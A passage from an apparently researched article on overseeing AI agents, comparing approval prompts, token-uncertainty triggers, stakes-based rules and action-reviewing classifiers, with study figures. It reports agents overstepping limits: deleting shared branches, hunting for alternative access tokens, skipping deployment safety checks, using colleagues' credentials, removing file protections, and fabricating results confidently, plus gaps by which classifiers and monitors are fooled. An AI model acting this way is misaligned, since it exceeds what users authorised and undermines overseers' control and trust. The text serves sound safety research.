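Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested less frequent approval prompts on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. The second had to approve only the actions a language model had selected in advance, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules such as "always ask before spending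 money".

| | Every action | Chosen by a model | Chosen by the user's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about unrequested actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model's choices removed 44% of the prompts, and people still blocked nearly as many unrequested actions. But they did not get better at catching these actions. In the two-detector model, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who adjusted fully to the higher precision would have gone from catching 78% to 92%.

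Eighteen actions may have been too few for people to notice that the prompts were better chosen, or to tire of poorly chosen ones. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions. Of those who approved each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

The third group did worst, even though its members had chosen when the assistant should ask for approval. They picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A company that adds a pause before a risky action can't assume that the person will reject the action.

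A justified alarm may make reviewers more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for this. If the effect is real, it is a reason to prefer a precise trigger, because fewer false alarms would come between the justified ones.

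Well-placed pauses can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) scheduled pauses to minimise the expected total time for a task, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. The pauses cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred them. The schedule did not use token probabilities, and the comparison doesn't show whether people check more carefully when there are fewer pauses.

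Developers' preferences partly support a trigger based on uncertainty. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, as in the kettle example, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. A company can arrange the second kind of check-in without an uncertainty score.

### Showing the reviewer the uncertain tokens

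Once the agent has paused, the software could also show the reviewer which tokens the model was unsure of. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this on 192 people without medical jobs. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, and half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and the last saw each word shaded red according to its token probability.

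| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each step of the argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the model about six percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy didn't improve. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as a sign that most of the answer was sound. If the same happened when people reviewed an agent, they would approve more of its bad actions as well as more of its good ones.

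People seem to have used the scores for each step instead of checking for themselves. Those who saw the scores opened the model's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less.

The levels of detail also differed in the source of their scores, since only the shading came from token probabilities and the model stated the other scores itself. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated, as most products would. The participants had no medical expertise, whereas a reviewer who knows the shop's orders might make better use of a highlighted digit.

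Programmers who could judge a model's output themselves didn't benefit from seeing its improbable tokens highlighted. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three pieces of faulty code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer corrected one piece without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to change. The two kinds of highlighting marked about the same amount of text.

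| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on improbable tokens, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The improbable tokens often appeared where the model had several acceptable ways to continue, such as at the start of a new statement or in a variable name. In one task, the only change needed to pass the tests was to delete a stray "0", but highlighting by probability missed it and marked correct code.

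The highlights for likely edits were close to an answer key because they marked the tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same three pieces of code. A company could train a similar predictor on its reviewers' past corrections, but it would be less accurate on new cases.

For the kettle cancellation, a highlight on the 8 would mark the right place but wouldn't show which order the customer meant. The software could use the same probabilities to find 5197, the order number the model nearly wrote, and show both orders side by side. The reviewer would then have a specific question to answer, unlike the participants who ran generic checks. No one has tested whether this raises the catch rate, and it works only when the model's uncertainty appears in the tokens of the tool call.

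## Mistakes made with confidence, and triggers that do not rely on uncertainty

An uncertainty trigger can stop only the mistakes that the model wrote with high uncertainty. If the shop's agent finds just one of the customer's two kettle orders, it may write the wrong order number with a probability close to one. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the step's score is similar to that of a correct cancellation. Other triggers use information outside the model's probabilities, such as how much damage an action could do or whether the user asked for it.

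### Errors that leave little trace in the probabilities

Models can be certain of a wrong answer even when they are able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked factual questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then asked the same questions in a slightly different setting, for example in the voice of a child with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. For each measure of certainty (the first token's probability, the margin and semantic entropy), they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With every measure, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold.

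Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its wrong answers. About a fifth of the base model's wrong answers had a probability of 0.5 or higher, and after tuning about a fifth had 0.9 or higher. Simhi and colleagues excluded questions to which the model didn't know the answer, so their figures don't measure how often a model is certain of a false belief.

Some errors look as certain as correct output, so no threshold can separate the two. In *Confident but Wrong* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small model, was used to correct translations. The words it should have changed but left alone had an average probability of 0.95, the same as the words it was right to leave alone. Digits may be a particular problem for the shop. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that five models gave digits and formatting higher certainty than words on average, so a threshold fitted to an agent's messages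 might rarely flag an order number.

An agent can also misread an instruction the same way every time. Suppose the shop calls an order "pending" until the courier collects it, but the agent takes the word to mean "not yet packed". *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on terms without giving them the local meanings. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement among ten sampled answers and the model's stated confidence each detected errors with an AUROC of only about 0.62.

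Wrong tool results are another source of confident errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks with faults introduced into their tools. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% probably weren't real detections. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points.

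Some of these faults barely change the probabilities. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, changed one field in an order record from the retail tasks of τ²-bench and computed Qwen3-8B's probabilities for its 17 possible next actions. With the correct record, the median entropy was about 0.005 out of a maximum of 2.83. When the model was nearly certain with the correct record, a false payment ID raised the entropy by at most 0.002. A false order status had more effect in a few cases, and sometimes made the agent more likely to choose a tool that changes records. By the next step, the typical change in entropy was again close to zero.

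Agents sometimes express doubt in their reasoning but don't act on it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted tool results. For web search, the models adopted the corrupted results in 68.0% of cases. In some cases, the agents questioned the result in their reasoning or even stated the correct answer, but they still passed on the corrupted content and rarely warned the user.

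### Actions the user did not authorise

An agent may understand exactly what an action does and still lack permission to take it. In an incident Anthropic described in March 2026, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

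Anthropic gives no token probabilities for this incident, but the agent was probably confident when it wrote the delete command, because the branch names came from a list it had just read. Any doubt about which branches the user meant would have arisen earlier, when the agent chose to list the branches on the server. A trigger might therefore have flagged the harmless listing step and then let the deletion through.

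In other cases from the same account, an agent searched for alternative access tokens after a login error, and another retried a failed deployment with an option that skips the safety check. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write such a command, not whether the user would allow it. An agent that would skip the check every time gives that action a high probability.

Repeated sampling may not help either. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four coding agents the same request to tidy up a project, and three of them deleted a file they should have kept. If different agents make the same mistake, several samples from one agent may well all contain it.

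Serious overreach seems uncommon in ordinary work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three recent models continue 100 real coding sessions in situations that invited overreach. Average overreach scores were between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. However, the rate of the behaviour under test ranged from 1% to 94% across the situations. The models used a colleague's credentials, for example, in only 1% to 6% of sessions.

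### Rules based on stakes

The simplest alternative is to pause the agent before certain kinds of action, whatever its uncertainty score. Anthropic lets users set a permission for each action, so they can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI's network policy for its own coding agents allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A rule requiring approval for deletions would have paused the agent before it deleted the remote branches.

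Pausing before every irreversible action might interrupt people less than an uncertainty trigger does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would pause eight times per 1,000 actions, compared with 125 in the first section's example. But about half of the tool calls came from software engineering. An agent that cancels orders all day would pause far more often, and most of those cancellations would be correct.

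A rule can be more selective if it uses facts that software can check. Before the agent cancels the kettle order, the software could search the account for another pending order with the same product and pause only if it finds one. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) supports this approach. In its tests, agents without such checks always chose the right tool but acted on the wrong record in about a quarter of runs. Policies that accounted for the record's identity eliminated these errors. The tests focused on ambiguous records, so errors would be rarer in ordinary use.

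Rules work better when software enforces them than when they are written in the agent's instructions. When Lim and Neo made a file read-only, some agents removed the protection and edited the file. After Lim and Neo added a written prohibition to the project's instructions, two models stopped doing this, but Kimi K3 continued.

Software rules have gaps too, because a coding agent can do the same thing in many ways. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that begins with "python". That rule allows almost anything the agent might put in a script.

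### A classifier that checks each action

Another option is to have a separate model judge whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic built a system of this kind, called auto mode, for Claude Code. Fixed rules first let through actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier in two stages:

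1. A fast filter answers with a single token, yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
2. If the filter blocks the action, the same model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward approval and keeps out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. However, it also means the classifier can't check some facts. If the user never named a job, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

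| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. Out of 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would catch about nine of the ten bad ones and raise about 850 false alarms. Both stages together would catch about eight and raise about 40 false alarms, which increases precision from 1% to 17%. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a token score with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch only about 3% of bad steps at the same false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

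The sample has only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for changes to a proposed code update, but hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

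Ambiguous requests are much harder for the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions, partly because file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something, never reach the classifier. Among the actions it did evaluate, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, which is no better than chance. Ji and colleagues stress that their test differs from ordinary use and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures.

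Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences between their projects may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

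OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, but it checks only actions that reach outside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, a separate agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

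The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It can't stop harm inside the sandbox, and testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. Some requests bypass the reviewer. When Codex requests approval to operate another application on the user's computer, OpenAI sends the request directly to the user.

Both companies involve a person only as a last resort. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The software asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a single false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

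### Questions from the agent itself

An agent can also stop on its own and ask. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of making an assumption.

In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, which reported on the study, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

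Claude therefore asks more often when tasks are harder, but this doesn't show that it asks at the right step. Token scores have the same limitation, since they can reflect a task's difficulty without locating the error. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often Claude asks. Many stops also had little to do with doubt about the request. Claude made 35% of its stops to offer a choice of approaches and 11% to get approval before an action, compared with 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

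Models can state high confidence even when a task fails. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the chance of success on 100 difficult coding tasks. On runs that failed, 62% of the estimates were 0.7 or higher. When asked to look for faults, the models gave such high estimates on 45% of failures, compared with 72% under an ordinary review.

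*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar overconfidence in GPT-5.1, whose stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks. Asking an agent for more detail about its uncertainty may also distract it. Across five models, average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most detailed one.

An agent that doesn't realise it has misread a request has no reason to ask about it. Relying on the agent to ask questions therefore misses many of the same errors that token scores miss. A rule based on stakes or a check of the shop's records can still catch them.

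### Token scores as one input among several

The cost rule already combines stakes and uncertainty, because the stakes set the threshold and the score gives the estimated risk. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) argues that when a model reviews code, the prospect of more harmful errors should lower the threshold for rejection without changing the estimated risk. Different decisions may also need different thresholds. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that an agent can be overconfident about whether to call a tool and underconfident about its final answer, or the reverse.

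When the uncertainty score is high, the software can try a less expensive option before asking a person. *ReDAct* tested handing uncertain steps to a stronger model. Asking the same model to reconsider costs even less, but it can cancel a justified alarm. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) used low confidence to trigger self-reflection, and in some failed runs the agent invented a solution and its confidence rose from about 0.5 to 0.9.

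Uncertainty signals from outside the model may be more useful than the model's own. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini decide which medical papers belonged in a literature review. In one version, a separate classifier marked doubtful papers and added its scores to the prompt for those papers only. This version found an average of 92% of the relevant papers, the highest of any version, and used 5% more tokens, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In another version, the model received the classifier's scores only after its own answer had sounded unsure. That happened with 22.2% of papers, and the model never changed its decision.

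Other combinations are designed to catch confident errors. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) added a measure of the model's internal activations to token entropy and caught some wrong answers that entropy alone missed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) used a second model to check the agent's work against the tools' actual output. Without this monitor, 6% to 26% of runs with a failed tool ended in a confident fabrication, and the monitor reduced that share.

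Token probabilities can also be computed for what the agent reads. Xu and colleagues computed how surprising each tool result was, given the conversation so far. A false payment ID raised this measure in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct ID had appeared earlier, and in none of the six where it hadn't. A false order status, which often conflicted only with the shop's policy, had no consistent effect. The researchers didn't use this measure to pause an agent.

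A human reviewer adds little after an automatic check if both catch the same errors. In Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, the classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. More careful reviewers would presumably catch more, especially if they could see information the classifier lacks.

The shop might start with rules that send every large refund to a person and let every lookup run. Token scores would apply to the actions in between, and a lightweight check would examine each flagged step before a person did. This sequence is only a proposal, but suppose the 125 flagged steps in the first section's example go to a checker that passes on 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The reviewer then receives about 34 steps, 24 of them bad, so precision rises from 24% to 72%.

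With the checker, the reviewer would stop about 22 errors instead of 20 if they became more willing to reject flagged steps, as the two-detector model predicts. If their catch rate stayed the same, they would stop about 16, because the checker dismisses six justified alarms. The 20 errors that the token score missed would still go through unless a rule caught them.

These figures assume the checker doesn't share the agent's blind spots. If the order lookup returned only one kettle order, a checker that reads the same transcript will probably approve the cancellation too. A new search of the customer's account could find the second order.
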